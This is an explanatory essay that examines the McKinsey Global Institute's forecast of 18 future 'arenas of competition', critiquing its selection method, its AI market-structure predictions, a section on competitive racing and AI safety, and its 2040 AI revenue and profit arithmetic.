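# McKinsey Global Institute's "The Next Big Arenas of Competition" and its forecast for AI

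## What the report is and how it identified the fast-changing industries of 2005 to 2020

*The Next Big Arenas of Competition* is a long-range business forecast that the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI), the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey & Company, published in October 2024. Chris Bradley, Michael Chui, Kevin Russell and colleagues wrote it. They expect 18 industries to lead the world economy in growth and in shifts of market share up to 2040, and estimate that these industries together could bring in $29 trillion to $48 trillion of revenue that year.

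Three of the 18 arenas concern AI directly: semiconductors, cloud services, and AI software and services. The last of these is MGI's category for companies that sell software and services incorporating AI, and it excludes the hardware that AI runs on. In *To find the economy’s future growth engines*, a commentary for Fortune, Bradley and Birshan (2024) list the other 15 as electric vehicles, batteries, shared autonomous vehicles, future air mobility, space, robotics, modular construction, nuclear fission, obesity drugs, non-medical biotechnology, e-commerce, digital advertising, cybersecurity, streaming video and video games. They estimate the arenas' combined profit in 2040 at $2 trillion to $6 trillion.

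MGI calls an industry an "arena" if it gains share of the whole economy and also sees unusually large shifts of market share among its own companies. MGI found 12 industries that fit this definition between 2005 and 2020, and based its forecast of 18 future arenas on them. It drew three conditions from the 12 (a step change in technology or business model, investment that rivals must match, and a large or growing market), then searched for industries that meet those conditions now.

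McKinsey's partners pay for MGI's research, and MGI states that no business, government or other institution commissions it, so no client paid for a particular finding. McKinsey still has a more general interest, because it sells strategy advice to the kind of company the forecast addresses, and a forecast of upheaval in 18 industries gives executives a reason to buy that advice. Michelson (2024), in *McKinsey Report*, a short digest for corporate innovation staff, recommends the forecast to boards, top executives and people working on research, acquisitions and strategy. Birshan, who co-wrote the forecast, co-leads McKinsey's Strategy & Corporate Finance Practice, and McKinsey was a sponsor of Fortune's Global Forum when the magazine ran the commentary. These ties don't make the numbers wrong, but they are a good reason to check how far the result depends on choices of method. Readers can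 do this using MGI's technical appendix, which includes the ranking table.

Three financial terms recur in what follows. Market capitalisation, or market cap, is the total value of a company's shares: the share price times the number of shares. It reflects what investors expect a company to earn later as well as what it earns now. The compound annual growth rate, or CAGR, is the constant yearly rate that leads from a first value to a last one:

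CAGR = (last value ÷ first value)^(1 ÷ number of years) − 1

An industry whose revenue grows from $100 billion to $400 billion in 15 years has a compound annual growth rate (CAGR) of 9.7 percent, whether it grew steadily or in one burst. Economic profit is after-tax operating profit minus the cost of the capital invested in the business. Suppose a company has $100 billion invested and its investors could earn 8 percent a year elsewhere at similar risk. Its capital costs $8 billion a year, so an after-tax operating profit of $10 billion leaves an economic profit of $2 billion. If it made only $6 billion, its economic profit would be minus $2 billion, even though its accounts would show a profit.

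### The companies, the industries and the two measures

MGI used a sample of 2,970 companies, filtered by size to exclude small firms. Many of the largest do business in several industries. Amazon, for example, sells goods online and rents out computing power, while Microsoft sells office software, cloud services and video games. MGI split such firms and assigned the parts to different industries. This is easier for revenue than for market cap. Companies publish their revenue by line of business, but Amazon has a single market cap, so any figure for its cloud business alone is an estimate.

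With the companies sorted into 57 industries, MGI calculated two things for each industry. The first, industry share growth, captures how much weight the industry gained in the whole sample:

Industry share growth = (industry total ÷ sample total, in 2020) − (industry total ÷ sample total, in 2005)

The result is in percentage points, which favours industries that end up big. An industry that grows from 10 to 12 percent of the sample scores two points, the same as one that grows from nothing to 2 percent. An industry whose share grows twentyfold, from 0.01 to 0.2 percent, scores less than a fifth of a point.

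The other measure is the shuffle rate, which captures movement inside the industry. MGI takes each company's share of its industry at the start and at the end, keeps only the companies whose share rose, and adds up the rises:

Shuffle rate = sum of (share in 2020 − share in 2005), over all companies that gained share

Suppose four companies have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of an industry. If the largest company's share falls to 25 percent, the smallest company's rises to 25, and the other two keep theirs, the shuffle rate is 15 points. A rate of zero means that every company kept its share, and a rate of 100 means that companies with no share at the start took the entire industry.

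MGI illustrates the range with two industries. In consumer electronics, the shuffle rate was 56 points. Apple's share of the industry rose from 5 to 38 percent, which accounts for 33 of those points, and all other gainers account for the remaining 23. In aerospace and defense, the rate was 18 points over the same years.

The shuffle rate counts market share as having "changed hands" both when a company wins customers from rivals and when its part of the industry grows faster than the rest, and it does not separate the two. Consumer electronics, for example, includes televisions and music players as well as telephones, and Apple sold no telephones in 2005. Part of Apple's gain came from smartphones growing faster than everything else in the category, which would have raised its share even if no television maker had lost a customer to it.

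### From four rankings to twelve industries

MGI calculated both measures twice, once with revenue and once with market cap. It then ranked the 57 industries on each of the four results and added each industry's ranks into a single score. Scores could range from 4, for an industry ranked first on all four, to 228, for one ranked last on all four, with an average of 116.

An industry also needed a market cap of at least $800 billion. The 12 that qualified were software, semiconductors, consumer internet, e-commerce, consumer electronics, biopharmaceuticals, industrial electronics, payments, video and audio entertainment, cloud services, electric vehicles, and information-enabled business services (companies that sell data and analysis to other companies).

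According to Bradley and Birshan, arenas had more than twice the revenue growth of other large industries and three times the growth in market cap. This is weak evidence that arenas are special, because MGI chose the 12 partly for their growth in revenue and market cap, so they were bound to beat the rest on both. MGI acknowledges this circularity in its 2026 update, *The race takes off in the next big arenas of competition*, which describes arenas as "by definition" the fastest-growing and most dynamic industries.

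The 12 industries' share of economic profit is more informative, because MGI did not use economic profit in the score. That share rose from 9 percent in 2005 to 49 percent in 2019. It is still linked to the selection, since investors pay more for companies that earn more, and a rising market cap helped an industry onto the list. The share could also have risen because other industries earned less, rather than because the 12 earned more, and an industry's economic profit can be negative. Even so, the increase is too large to dismiss, and it is the best evidence in this part of the forecast that the 12 have something in common beyond the way MGI picked them.

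### Semiconductors and the $800 billion line

Semiconductors, the industry that matters most to AI hardware, made the list because of growth, even though market shares among chip companies moved less between 2005 and 2020 than in the typical industry. Semiconductors ranked only 45th and 37th of 57 industries on the two shuffle rankings. Those places account for 82 of the industry's total score of 97, which leaves 15 for the two growth rankings, an average of 7.5 on each.

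This can happen because MGI adds an industry's ranks on the two measures, so a very good rank on one can offset a poor rank on the other, even though MGI defines an arena as having both high growth and large shifts in share. Semiconductors would have failed if MGI had required a rank in the top half on both.

Travel and leisure missed the list because of the size condition. Its score of 88 was nine points better than that of semiconductors, but its market cap was $788 billion, $12 billion below the minimum. With a minimum of $780 billion, it would have qualified and, on a list of twelve, replaced semiconductors. Nothing in the idea of an arena favours $800 billion over $780 billion. Few readers would think of hotels and restaurants as the model for an AI forecast, but their near miss shows that a round number determines which industries at the lower end of the list count as precedents.

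The semiconductor figure may understate how much market share moved, because the category combines memory chips, processors, graphics chips and contract manufacturing, and a large shift within one of them can look small in the total. Fifteen years may also be the wrong period for judging this industry, and MGI's update repeats the shuffle calculation for 2022 to 2025. But on MGI's numbers for 2005 to 2020, chips are a precedent for fast growth with fairly settled market shares, and they don't support the idea that growth on this scale comes with upheaval among the companies.

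### An older measure of the same thing

Economists had a measure very close to the shuffle rate long before MGI. Hymer and Pashigian (1962), in *Turnover of firms as a measure of market behavior*, proposed to judge competition by how much firms' shares move. The usual alternative, concentration, records how much of a market the largest firms hold at one moment, and it can stay the same while those firms trade places. Mazzucato and Tancioni (2005), in *Indices That Capture Creative Destruction*, give the formula:

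I = sum of |share now − share in the previous period|, over all companies

The vertical bars mean that a loss counts as a positive number, just like a gain. Shares always add up to 100 percent, so total gains equal total losses, provided that a newcomer counts as starting from zero and a company that disappears counts as falling to zero. The 1962 index is therefore exactly twice the shuffle rate when both cover the same companies and the same two dates. Consumer electronics would score 112 on the index and aerospace and defense 36, and the ranking of industries would be identical.

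Hymer and Pashigian's formula used shares of an industry's total assets, as Lima and Resende (2020) explain in *Market Share and Leadership Instability in Antitrust Analysis*, while MGI's uses revenue and market cap. Market cap changes much more easily than factories and equipment do. Mazzucato and Tancioni report that in cars and personal computers, share prices swung furthest beyond what later dividends could justify in the decades when innovation was most radical. Large price swings therefore seem to be a sign of the upheaval MGI is looking for, but half of its score depends on prices when they are least reliable as a measure of a company's value.

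The measures also differ in timing. Mazzucato and Tancioni compare each period with the one before, so a company that gains ten points and then loses them adds to the index twice. MGI compares only the two ends of a 15-year period, so the same company adds nothing. MGI's choice is defensible because it is looking for gradual shifts in one direction, and comparing end points isolates them. Hymer and Pashigian, quoted in Deutsch's *Static versus dynamic measures of aggregate concentration*, distinguish such shifts from constant back-and-forth, which may mean only that firms cannot maintain a stable agreement among themselves.

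MGI's size filters remove thousands of small companies, but this has little effect on the shuffle rate. Mazzucato and Tancioni note that small firms contribute little to the index because they hold so little of the market, and in their own calculations they use only the top ten firms in each industry.

Their study raises a more serious problem with MGI's definition, which is that growth and shifts in market share can happen together or a decade apart. In the American personal computer industry, firms grew fastest between 1974 and 1984, but market shares moved most between 1990 and 2000, after Intel's processors, Microsoft's Windows and the World Wide Web had ended IBM's control over the direction of the technology. A 15-year study beginning in 1974 would have found enormous growth and only moderate shifts in share. Semiconductors from 2005 to 2020 look rather like personal computers in the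 early 1980s. In cars, by contrast, shares were least stable in the first three decades of the twentieth century, when innovation was also most radical. An industry's place in MGI's ranking therefore depends partly on which years the study covers.

Some evidence also supports MGI's view. According to Lima and Resende, Kato and Honjo studied Japanese manufacturing from 1975 to 2002 and found that market leaders lost their position more often in growing industries and in industries that spend heavily on research. Growth and turnover among market leaders therefore tend to go together across many industries, but the link is too loose to predict much about a single industry such as AI.

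### Hindsight

Market share depends on how the market is defined. Hymer and Pashigian wrote that if leading firms shrink to almost nothing from one year to the next, the supposed industry "has been too narrowly defined". Lima and Resende see the opposite problem in the 1962 index, which covered very broad industries. They advise calculating shares at the most detailed level available, so that the companies compared are rivals.

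Some of MGI's 57 industries, such as aerospace and defense, are broad and had the same boundaries in 2005 as in 2020. Others, such as electric vehicles and cloud services, are narrow and hardly existed in 2005. Amazon opened its cloud business to outside customers in 2006, and Tesla delivered its first car in 2008. An analyst dividing up the economy in 2005 would have grouped electric cars with other cars and rented computing with other computer services. MGI could separate them because it knew in 2024 that they had grown quickly.

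Dividing an industry after the fact into a fast part and a slow part gives the fast part a higher growth rate than the whole industry had. The fast part is also likely to have a high shuffle rate, because almost every important company in a market that starts near zero is a newcomer. If electric vehicles had been counted as part of the car industry, Tesla's rise would have counted towards the shuffle rate for cars, and the older manufacturers' slow growth would have pulled down the growth figure.

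The size filter also introduces hindsight, because it uses values from 2020, the end of the period. An industry that grew quickly for ten years and then collapsed could not pass it. The list therefore includes only successes, so it does not show how often industries with the same early features failed. The results also depend on the choice of year. Tesla's market cap was about $75 billion at the end of 2019 and more than $650 billion a year later. At 2019 prices, electric vehicles would almost certainly have fallen far short of $800 billion.

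MGI concedes in the appendix that its industry boundaries are subjective, and it ran sensitivity checks on the selection. These checks are useful because they test whether the list changes when the settings do, but they cannot remove hindsight, because every setting still draws on data from people who knew how the period ended. A stricter test would take the industries as statisticians defined them in 2005, apply the method to information available that year, and count how many of the 12 it identified and how many others it selected wrongly. Bradley and Birshan come close to conceding that the method would do poorly on such a test when they write that nobody in 2005 could have foreseen all the ways the 12 developed.

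## From past industries to future ones, and AI as a race between companies

MGI drew three conditions from its 12 industries, called these conditions the "arena-creation potion", and used them to choose the 18 industries of the future. The conditions therefore matter more to the forecast than the 12 industries do.

One condition is a step change in technology or business model. It gives newcomers an opening because established companies' skills, equipment and customer relationships lose some of their value. In cloud computing, the change was largely in the business model, since customers could rent servers by the hour instead of buying them.

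Investment must also improve products enough to force rivals to respond. If one company spends more on research and its product becomes clearly better, customers start switching to it, and its competitors must spend more too or keep losing them. MGI calls this escalatory competition, in which companies must keep investing more in product quality to hold or win market share.

The remaining condition is a large or growing market, which determines how much of this spending a company can earn back. A $10 billion development programme may make sense in a market worth $200 billion a year, but probably not in one worth $1 billion.

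The conditions are meant to reinforce one another. A new technology makes better products possible, companies invest to build them, these attract more customers, and the larger market justifies more investment. Companies that keep up gain market share from those that don't. In a later article, the McKinsey Global Institute writes that the three elements, "when present and combined, result in high growth and high dynamism". This causal claim needs more support than a list of features that 12 successful industries shared.

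### Sutton's theory of sunk costs

Some of that support comes from economic theory. The idea of investment that rivals must match goes back to *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, a 1991 book by the economist John Sutton of the London School of Economics. A sunk cost is money that a company cannot recover if it leaves the market. Every entrant has to pay some sunk costs, such as the cost of a factory large enough to be efficient, and economists call these exogenous because technology determines them. Advertising and research are endogenous sunk costs because each company decides how much to spend on them to make customers value its product more.

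The distinction matters when a market grows. Suppose that customers spend a total of S, that N identical companies compete by choosing how much to produce, and that each paid a fixed cost F to enter. In a standard version of this model each company earns S ÷ N² before the entry cost, and newcomers keep arriving until that profit only just covers F:

S ÷ N² = F, so N = √(S ÷ F)

With sales of $100 billion and an entry cost of $1 billion, the market has room for ten companies. If sales grow to $400 billion, it has room for 20. As the market grows further, the number of companies rises without limit and each one's share shrinks towards zero.

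Now let companies also buy quality. Suppose that reaching quality level u costs an amount proportional to u^γ, where γ (gamma) measures how steeply the cost rises. Each company spends until one more dollar on quality would bring in only one more dollar of profit. In a very large market the number of companies then approaches a limit:

N + 1 ÷ N = 2 + γ ÷ 2

The limit does not depend on market size. If γ is 5, the limit is 4.3, so there is room for four companies however large the market becomes. If γ is 10, there is room for six. Growth raises what each company spends instead of letting more companies in. The limit is lower when quality is cheap, because a big spender can then get ahead of the others more easily.

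Sutton tested the theory on twenty food and drink markets in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Food and drink suit the test because some products, such as salt and sugar, are nearly identical whoever makes them, while others, such as soft drinks and breakfast cereals, depend heavily on advertising. Industries making near-identical products could be much less concentrated in larger countries, but a few companies held much of the market for heavily advertised products even in large countries. Later tests in other industries support most of the theory's predictions.

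MGI distinguishes three modes of competition and contrasts the escalatory mode with apparel and oil and gas. Both cases make sense in Sutton's terms, and they show that neither a large market nor heavy investment is enough to make an arena. Oil companies invest enormous sums in finding and pumping oil, but a barrel of a given grade sells for about the same price whoever produced it. Clothing companies can make better or more fashionable clothes, but rivals copy designs quickly and tastes change, so extra spending seldom wins a lasting lead across the whole market.

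According to the McKinsey Global Institute, the 12 past industries spent roughly twice as much on research and development, relative to their size, as other industries did. This is one important way they fit this account, since escalation should lead to heavy research spending. But growth could also explain part of the spending, because companies that expect their sales to rise have more reason to invest.

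But Sutton's theory explains only part of what MGI wants to explain. In a later review, *Market Structure* (2007), Sutton describes the focus of this work as differences between industries in concentration and firm size. In a market with only four companies, the same four can keep their places for decades. Heavy spending may even protect them, because a newcomer has to match it before making any sales. Semiconductors from 2005 to 2020, with very high research spending and fairly settled market shares, fit this pattern better than one of upheaval. In MGI's scheme, shifts in market share must come from the step change in technology, which the simple model above does not include. The model also takes the size of the market as given, so it cannot explain why an industry grows.

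### How MGI chose the 18

MGI expects four of the 12 past arenas to continue: semiconductors, cloud services, e-commerce and electric vehicles. It separates three more from older arenas: AI software and services from software, digital advertising from consumer internet, and streaming video from video and audio entertainment. The other 11 future arenas are new, including robotics, space, batteries and nuclear fission.

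Five of the 12 past arenas have no successor in the forecast: biopharmaceuticals, consumer electronics, industrial electronics, payments, and information-enabled business services. MGI also names eight near misses that it considered but left out.

The groups are not clearly distinct. MGI counts obesity drugs as a new arena, though they are part of biopharmaceuticals, which it dropped from its list. Cybersecurity also counts as new, though much of it is software. If MGI treated both as parts of older industries, as it does AI, it would count fewer new arenas and more continuing ones.

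A more serious weakness is that MGI published no score for the 18 future arenas. Readers can check in the appendix why travel and leisure missed the past list, but they can't do the same for the eight near misses on the future list. The choice rests on the judgement of people who know these industries well. Their judgement may be good, but outsiders can't repeat the process or find out how close the decisions were.

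### Whether the conditions predict anything

MGI drew the conditions from the same 12 industries it uses them to explain, so they were bound to fit. The third condition is also circular in another way, because a "growing market" is close to the result MGI wants to predict. It is useful to a forecaster only if the growth was visible in advance, or if the industry was small and the market it might take over was large.

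Solar panels show how much depends on interpretation. Between 2005 and 2020 the technology improved greatly, manufacturers invested heavily and the market grew many times over. An analyst in 2005 could easily have decided that the industry met all three conditions. Yet solar is not among the 12 arenas, and several leading manufacturers failed, including Germany's Q-Cells in 2012 and the main Chinese unit of Suntech in 2013. In hindsight, MGI's scheme can explain this outcome, because the companies were investing in capacity and lower costs, and customers saw little difference between panels. That explanation is reasonable, but it was much harder to give before prices fell.

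Early investment was not a reliable guide either. MGI found that between 2003 and 2007, most of the 12 industries each drew less than 3 percent of venture capital, which is money for young and risky companies. An even split among 57 industries would give each of them 1.8 percent, so 2.5 percent might have been a fairly large share. But an investor who looked only at the industries with the most venture capital would have missed most of the future arenas.

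MGI is careful in places, writing of "future potential arenas" and giving wide ranges for its 2040 estimates. These caveats fit the evidence better than the statement that the three conditions "result in" growth. The conditions are most useful for asking whether something important has changed in an industry, whether better products win customers, and whether the market can pay for the investment. An industry that fails on all three is a poor candidate, but MGI's evidence cannot show how often an industry that passes becomes an arena.

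### A few model makers and many applications

AI is a strong candidate by these criteria. The step change came with models that can write, program and answer questions in ordinary language. Developers improve them by spending more on computing power, data and researchers, and the possible market includes much of office work.

These features also explain why it makes sense to treat AI separately from the rest of software. A conventional program costs very little to run for one more customer, whereas an AI model uses expensive chips every time it answers. The spending that rivals must match is also concentrated in AI, while much of the older business software changes slowly. But separating AI makes growth look faster, as does separating electric vehicles from the rest of the car industry, and the line becomes harder to draw as ordinary software companies add AI to their products.

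MGI expects a few companies to continue to dominate frontier models, the largest and most capable general-purpose models of their time, and many sellers to share the market for applications built on them. Sutton's theory supports the forecast about frontier models. Training is a sunk cost that developers choose to increase to improve quality, and it doesn't depend on how many people later use the model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said training GPT-4, the company's 2023 model, cost more than $100 million. A larger market justifies spending more on a model, so it doesn't necessarily make room for more developers.

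Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, reach a similar view by studying the industry's costs directly. They find fierce competition among the leading developers, but also large economies of scale and scope that could concentrate the market later. One of their concerns is vertical integration, where one company controls several stages of production, such as the cloud servers, the model and the application. An application developer may then depend on a supplier that is also a competitor.

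Applications are easier to enter because a small company can pay to use someone else's model. Sutton's later book, *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), gives a reason the applications market might stay divided among many companies. An industry can spend heavily on research and still have many companies if it consists of separate submarkets, where progress on one product does little to improve another. Sutton's example is flowmeters, which measure the flow of liquids and gases and come in many designs for different uses. Software for hospitals and software for law firms may be separate in the same way.

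Unlike a flowmeter, a general-purpose model can serve many submarkets. The same training can improve medical, legal and programming work at once, and a frontier developer can sell the finished application itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both began selling programming agents in 2025, competing with companies that were paying to use their models. If general models become good enough to replace specialised products, the submarkets merge, and the few frontier companies could take much of the application business too. MGI's picture of many application sellers therefore depends on customers continuing to need something the general model lacks, such as private data, links to existing systems or someone who takes legal responsibility.

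MGI leaves open several matters that could undermine either half of its forecast. Shortages of chips or electricity would favour companies that had already secured supplies. Governments can also favour some companies over others. American export controls have restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their products.

Open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, push the other way. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Maslej et al., 2025) found that the gap between the best and tenth-best models on one ranking, based on users' blind comparisons, had fallen from 11.9 to 5.4 percent in about a year. A market can have few companies even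 when their products are similar in quality, since the firms in Sutton's model are identical, but the narrow gap weakens the case for high profits. If customers come to see frontier models as interchangeable, AI could resemble solar panels, with enormous growth and most of the benefit going to users. Who keeps the value is one of the questions MGI leaves open.

### The race and its critics

MGI treats this rivalry mostly as good news. It describes an "arms race" of investment as a source of growth, and in 2026 Forbes published an MGI article titled *The race is on in the next big arenas of competition*. The description is useful to a company deciding where to invest, because a business that knows its rivals will double their spending can decide early whether to match them or leave.

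Other writers have applied the idea to countries. The World Economic Forum's *How China can best position itself for growth* (2025) uses MGI's list to assess China's prospects. It describes Chinese companies as well placed, but lists collaboration among the keys to success, along with fundamental innovation and education. A blogger writing as busaningcaweni, in *McKinsey Global Institute's Big Arenas Report Shows Bias Against the Global South*, accepts that the 18 industries matter but sees in the forecast a "persistent bias" that marginalises Africa and other poorer regions. The objection has some basis, because MGI's sample excludes small companies, so countries with few large ones barely appear in the history from which it drew its conditions. But a forecast that most revenue will go to companies elsewhere could still be accurate, even if it is unwelcome.

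Another criticism is that MGI's entry on AI treats safety as a question about regulation, one of the outside factors that could change how the industry develops. Researchers who study AI risk think the competition itself may lead developers to take less care.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) set out the argument as a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams are trying to build a powerful AI first. Each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and precautions slow it down. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much it minds losing. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader chooses

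s = lead over the next team ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. A smaller lead makes the leader less careful, so the close competition that economists usually want in a market makes disaster more likely here.

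The percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of real danger. The model has a single winner and a single finish, whereas AI companies release new products every few months and several can prosper together. It also assumes that safety only slows a team down, but in a market, customers pay for some kinds of safety as part of a product's quality. A bank will prefer an AI model that doesn't leak its data or invent figures, so escalatory competition should increase spending on these problems. This argument is weaker for harms to people outside the sale, such as the victims of a cyberattack that an AI model helped carry out. Customers have little reason to pay extra to prevent those harms, and a company that spends on prevention anyway may fall behind one that doesn't.

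There is some direct evidence that developers take their rivals into account. In the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out how it handles severe risks, OpenAI states that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its conditions for doing so include acknowledging the change publicly and not meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm. The clause shows that a leading developer wanted this option in writing, though it doesn't show that OpenAI has lowered a safeguard. Bengio and colleagues (2025) likewise warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that competitive pressure may lead companies to invest less in managing risks than they otherwise would.

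The case for competition is strong too. Maslej and colleagues report that the price of using a model as capable as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (word fragments) between November 2022 and October 2024. Better chips and more efficient models made much of that fall possible, but a monopolist would have had less reason to pass the savings on. Even in a concentrated market, customers can gain from escalating investment if better quality is worth more to them than the higher prices that weak competition allows. Rivals can also examine each other, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2025 when they tested each other's models for safety problems and published what they found.

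In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, fewer competing teams generally means less danger, but Korinek and Vipra warn that a concentrated AI industry could give a few companies unprecedented power. Shared safety rules could let several companies compete while limiting what they gain by cutting precautions. But the rules work only if they bind every serious competitor, including those in other countries, which is harder to arrange when nations are also competing.

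## How the 2040 revenue and profit figures for AI, cloud and chips were calculated

MGI assumed that companies selling AI software and services will receive 10 to 20 percent of the value AI creates for its users. This percentage, called the capture rate, affects the 2040 figures for AI more than any other input.

The calculation itself is short:

Revenue = economic potential × capture rate

Profit = revenue × profit margin

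Economic potential is the yearly value AI could create for all its users if they adopted it across the uses MGI studied. Analytical AI, which finds patterns in data and makes predictions, accounts for $9.4 trillion to $15 trillion a year. Generative AI, which produces text, images and code, accounts for $6.1 trillion to $7.9 trillion. The total is $15.5 trillion to $22.9 trillion.

MGI's lower revenue figure is 10 percent of the lower total, or about $1.5 trillion, and its higher figure is 20 percent of the higher total, or $4.6 trillion. Sales in 2022 were $85 billion, so they would have to grow by 17 to 25 percent a year for 18 years. The two combinations that MGI did not use are also informative:

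| | Potential of $15.5 trillion | Potential of $22.9 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Capture rate of 10 percent | $1.55 trillion | $2.29 trillion |
| Capture rate of 20 percent | $3.10 trillion | $4.58 trillion |

Using the higher potential instead of the lower one raises revenue by 48 percent, while using the higher capture rate doubles it. The width of the revenue range therefore depends more on the assumed capture rate than on years of research into how companies might use AI.

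The $4.6 trillion case also requires AI to be cheap enough for companies to adopt it almost everywhere, while sellers still keep a fifth of the value. These conditions tend to conflict, because if competition pushes prices down, more customers will use AI but sellers will keep less of its value. Revenue would then be closer to the $2.3 trillion in the top right of the table.

### Where the value figures come from

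MGI took both parts of the economic potential from its own earlier studies. The analytical part is based on *Notes from the AI frontier*, a discussion paper from April 2018. For that paper, MGI collected more than 400 examples of how companies could use data analysis, covering 19 industries and nine business functions such as marketing and manufacturing. It estimated that these uses could be worth a total of $9.5 trillion to $15.4 trillion a year, slightly more than the figure in the 2024 forecast.

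Only about 40 percent of that total, or $3.5 trillion to $5.8 trillion, came from deep learning (neural networks with many layers), which is what MGI meant by AI in 2018. Traditional statistics and simpler kinds of machine learning made up the rest. If MGI had counted only deep learning and generative AI in 2024, the economic potential would have been $9.6 trillion to $13.7 trillion, and AI revenue in 2040 would have been about $1 trillion to $2.7 trillion.

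Some of the older methods also count as AI today, so excluding them all would go too far. But companies were already using many of them. In 69 percent of the examples, deep learning improved on an analysis that companies could do by other means. Neural networks were the only method that worked in just 16 percent. A company that has forecast its sales with ordinary statistics for 20 years benefits from this, but it doesn't need to buy anything new from an AI company to keep doing it.

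The value of a technology to one company can also differ from its value to the economy. McKinsey Global Institute gives the example of a European trucking company that cut its fuel costs by 15 percent with sensors and live coaching for drivers. If every trucking company did the same, the world would burn less fuel. In another example, shops that tailor their offers to individual customers increase their sales by 1 to 2 percent. Some of those sales come from other shops, so much of the gain cancels out if every shop does it. Adding up the benefits to individual companies therefore overstates their combined benefit.

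The age of the figures has the opposite effect. MGI measured the 2018 potential against companies' 2016 revenue. The world economy will be much larger in 2040, so the same percentage savings would be worth more. MGI warned in 2018 that its numbers "are not forecasts for a particular period", but in 2024 it used them to calculate a revenue figure for 2040.

The generative AI part comes from *The economic potential of generative AI*, which MGI published in June 2023. It valued 63 specific uses at $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. The remaining $3.5 trillion came from time workers could save on other tasks. MGI adds all of this to the value of analytical AI, but both studies find much of the value in marketing, sales and customer service. A call centre that has already used analytical AI to shorten its calls has less time left for generative AI to save, so adding the two probably counts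 some savings twice.

### From potential value to sales

Potential value is not a forecast of demand, because companies don't adopt every technology that could help them. The 2018 paper has an example of this too. An airline could use facial recognition to speed up boarding, but the time saved might not justify the cost and the loss of privacy. A demand forecast would include a term for adoption:

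Revenue = economic potential × share adopted × capture rate

MGI's calculation leaves out the middle term, the share of uses that companies adopt, which is the same as setting it to 100 percent. If companies adopted only half of the uses by 2040, weighted by value, revenue would be $0.8 trillion to $2.3 trillion. There is reason to doubt full adoption by then, because MGI estimated in a 2023 study that half of today's work activities would be automated sometime between 2030 and 2060, with 2045 as the midpoint. AI has improved quickly since that study, so those dates may now be too late, but 100 percent by 2040 is still a strong assumption.

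MGI generally replies to such objections that its figures are scenarios with stated assumptions, not predictions. This is partly fair, because anyone who disagrees with an input can replace it and work out a new result. But MGI's range reflects only the uncertainty in the inputs it varied, which were the economic potential, the capture rate and the margin. It assumed complete adoption in both cases.

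The capture rate is harder to check. The best-known estimate of how much innovators keep comes from the economist William Nordhaus, who studied American business outside farming since the Second World War. He found that innovators captured about 2.2 percent of the total benefit of their innovations, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of his 2004 study. They keep about 7 percent at first, but this profit shrinks as competitors catch up. Users get nearly all the rest through lower prices and better products.

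MGI's 10 to 20 percent looks far too high beside 2.2 percent, but the two numbers measure different things. Nordhaus counted profit, while MGI's capture rate is a share of value received as revenue, most of which AI companies will spend on staff, computing and other costs. Multiplying the capture rate by MGI's profit margins of 15 to 20 percent gives a figure closer to Nordhaus's:

10 percent × 15 percent = 1.5 percent

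20 percent × 20 percent = 4 percent

Sellers' profit would therefore be 1.5 to 4 percent of the value AI creates, a range that includes Nordhaus's 2.2 percent. Nordhaus counted only profit above the normal return on capital, while MGI's measure includes the normal return, so MGI's percentages would be lower if calculated his way. The comparison supports MGI's assumption only loosely, because Nordhaus's figure is an average for a whole economy over half a century, and individual industries can differ greatly from it.

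Nordhaus also gave an example of how much can depend on this share. Suppose that the "new economy" of computers and the internet made up 5 percent of American output, and that its productivity growth jumped from 5 to 15 percent a year after 1995. If its companies could keep 90 percent of the benefit as profit, their value would rise by $6 trillion, close to the stock market's actual rise between 1995 and 2000. If the share was anywhere near 2.2 percent, investors paid far too much for the companies, even if they were right about the technology's benefits. Stock prices fell sharply from 2000.

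### Software margins and computing bills

MGI's 2040 figures measure profit as NOPLAT (net operating profit less adjusted taxes), which is revenue minus operating costs and taxes, before interest on debt. A chart note in McKinsey's *Dynamic industries to watch* explains that MGI chose the margins by matching each arena to the most similar industries in its company database. For AI software and services, MGI used the software industry, which gave margins of 15 to 20 percent and a profit of $230 billion to $920 billion. The upper figure is four times the lower one because it combines higher potential, a higher capture rate and a higher margin.

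AI companies have different costs from software companies, their natural comparison, so their profit margins can be lower. For example, a software company might spend $20 of every $100 in sales on running its service and $55 on research, marketing and administration. That leaves $25 before tax and, at a tax rate of 20 percent, $20 after tax. An AI company with the same other expenses but a computing bill of $40 would have $5 left before tax and $4 after tax, so its margin would be 4 percent instead of 20.

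Computing could become cheap enough to close this gap, and AI companies may need fewer employees for each dollar of sales. Both would raise margins if prices stayed the same. But rivals benefit from cheaper computing too, and if their models are similar, competition will force companies to pass much of the saving on to customers. The profit figure depends on the margin as much as on any other input. At a 5 percent margin, sales of $4.6 trillion would produce $230 billion in profit, the same as in MGI's lowest case.

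Unlike economic profit, NOPLAT also leaves out the cost of capital. An AI company with $100 billion in sales and a 15 percent margin adds $15 billion to MGI's profit total. If it has invested $200 billion in data centres and model development, and its capital costs 8 percent a year, its economic profit is minus $1 billion. The difference is small for conventional software companies, which need little equipment, but could be large for AI and cloud companies.

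### Chips and cloud services

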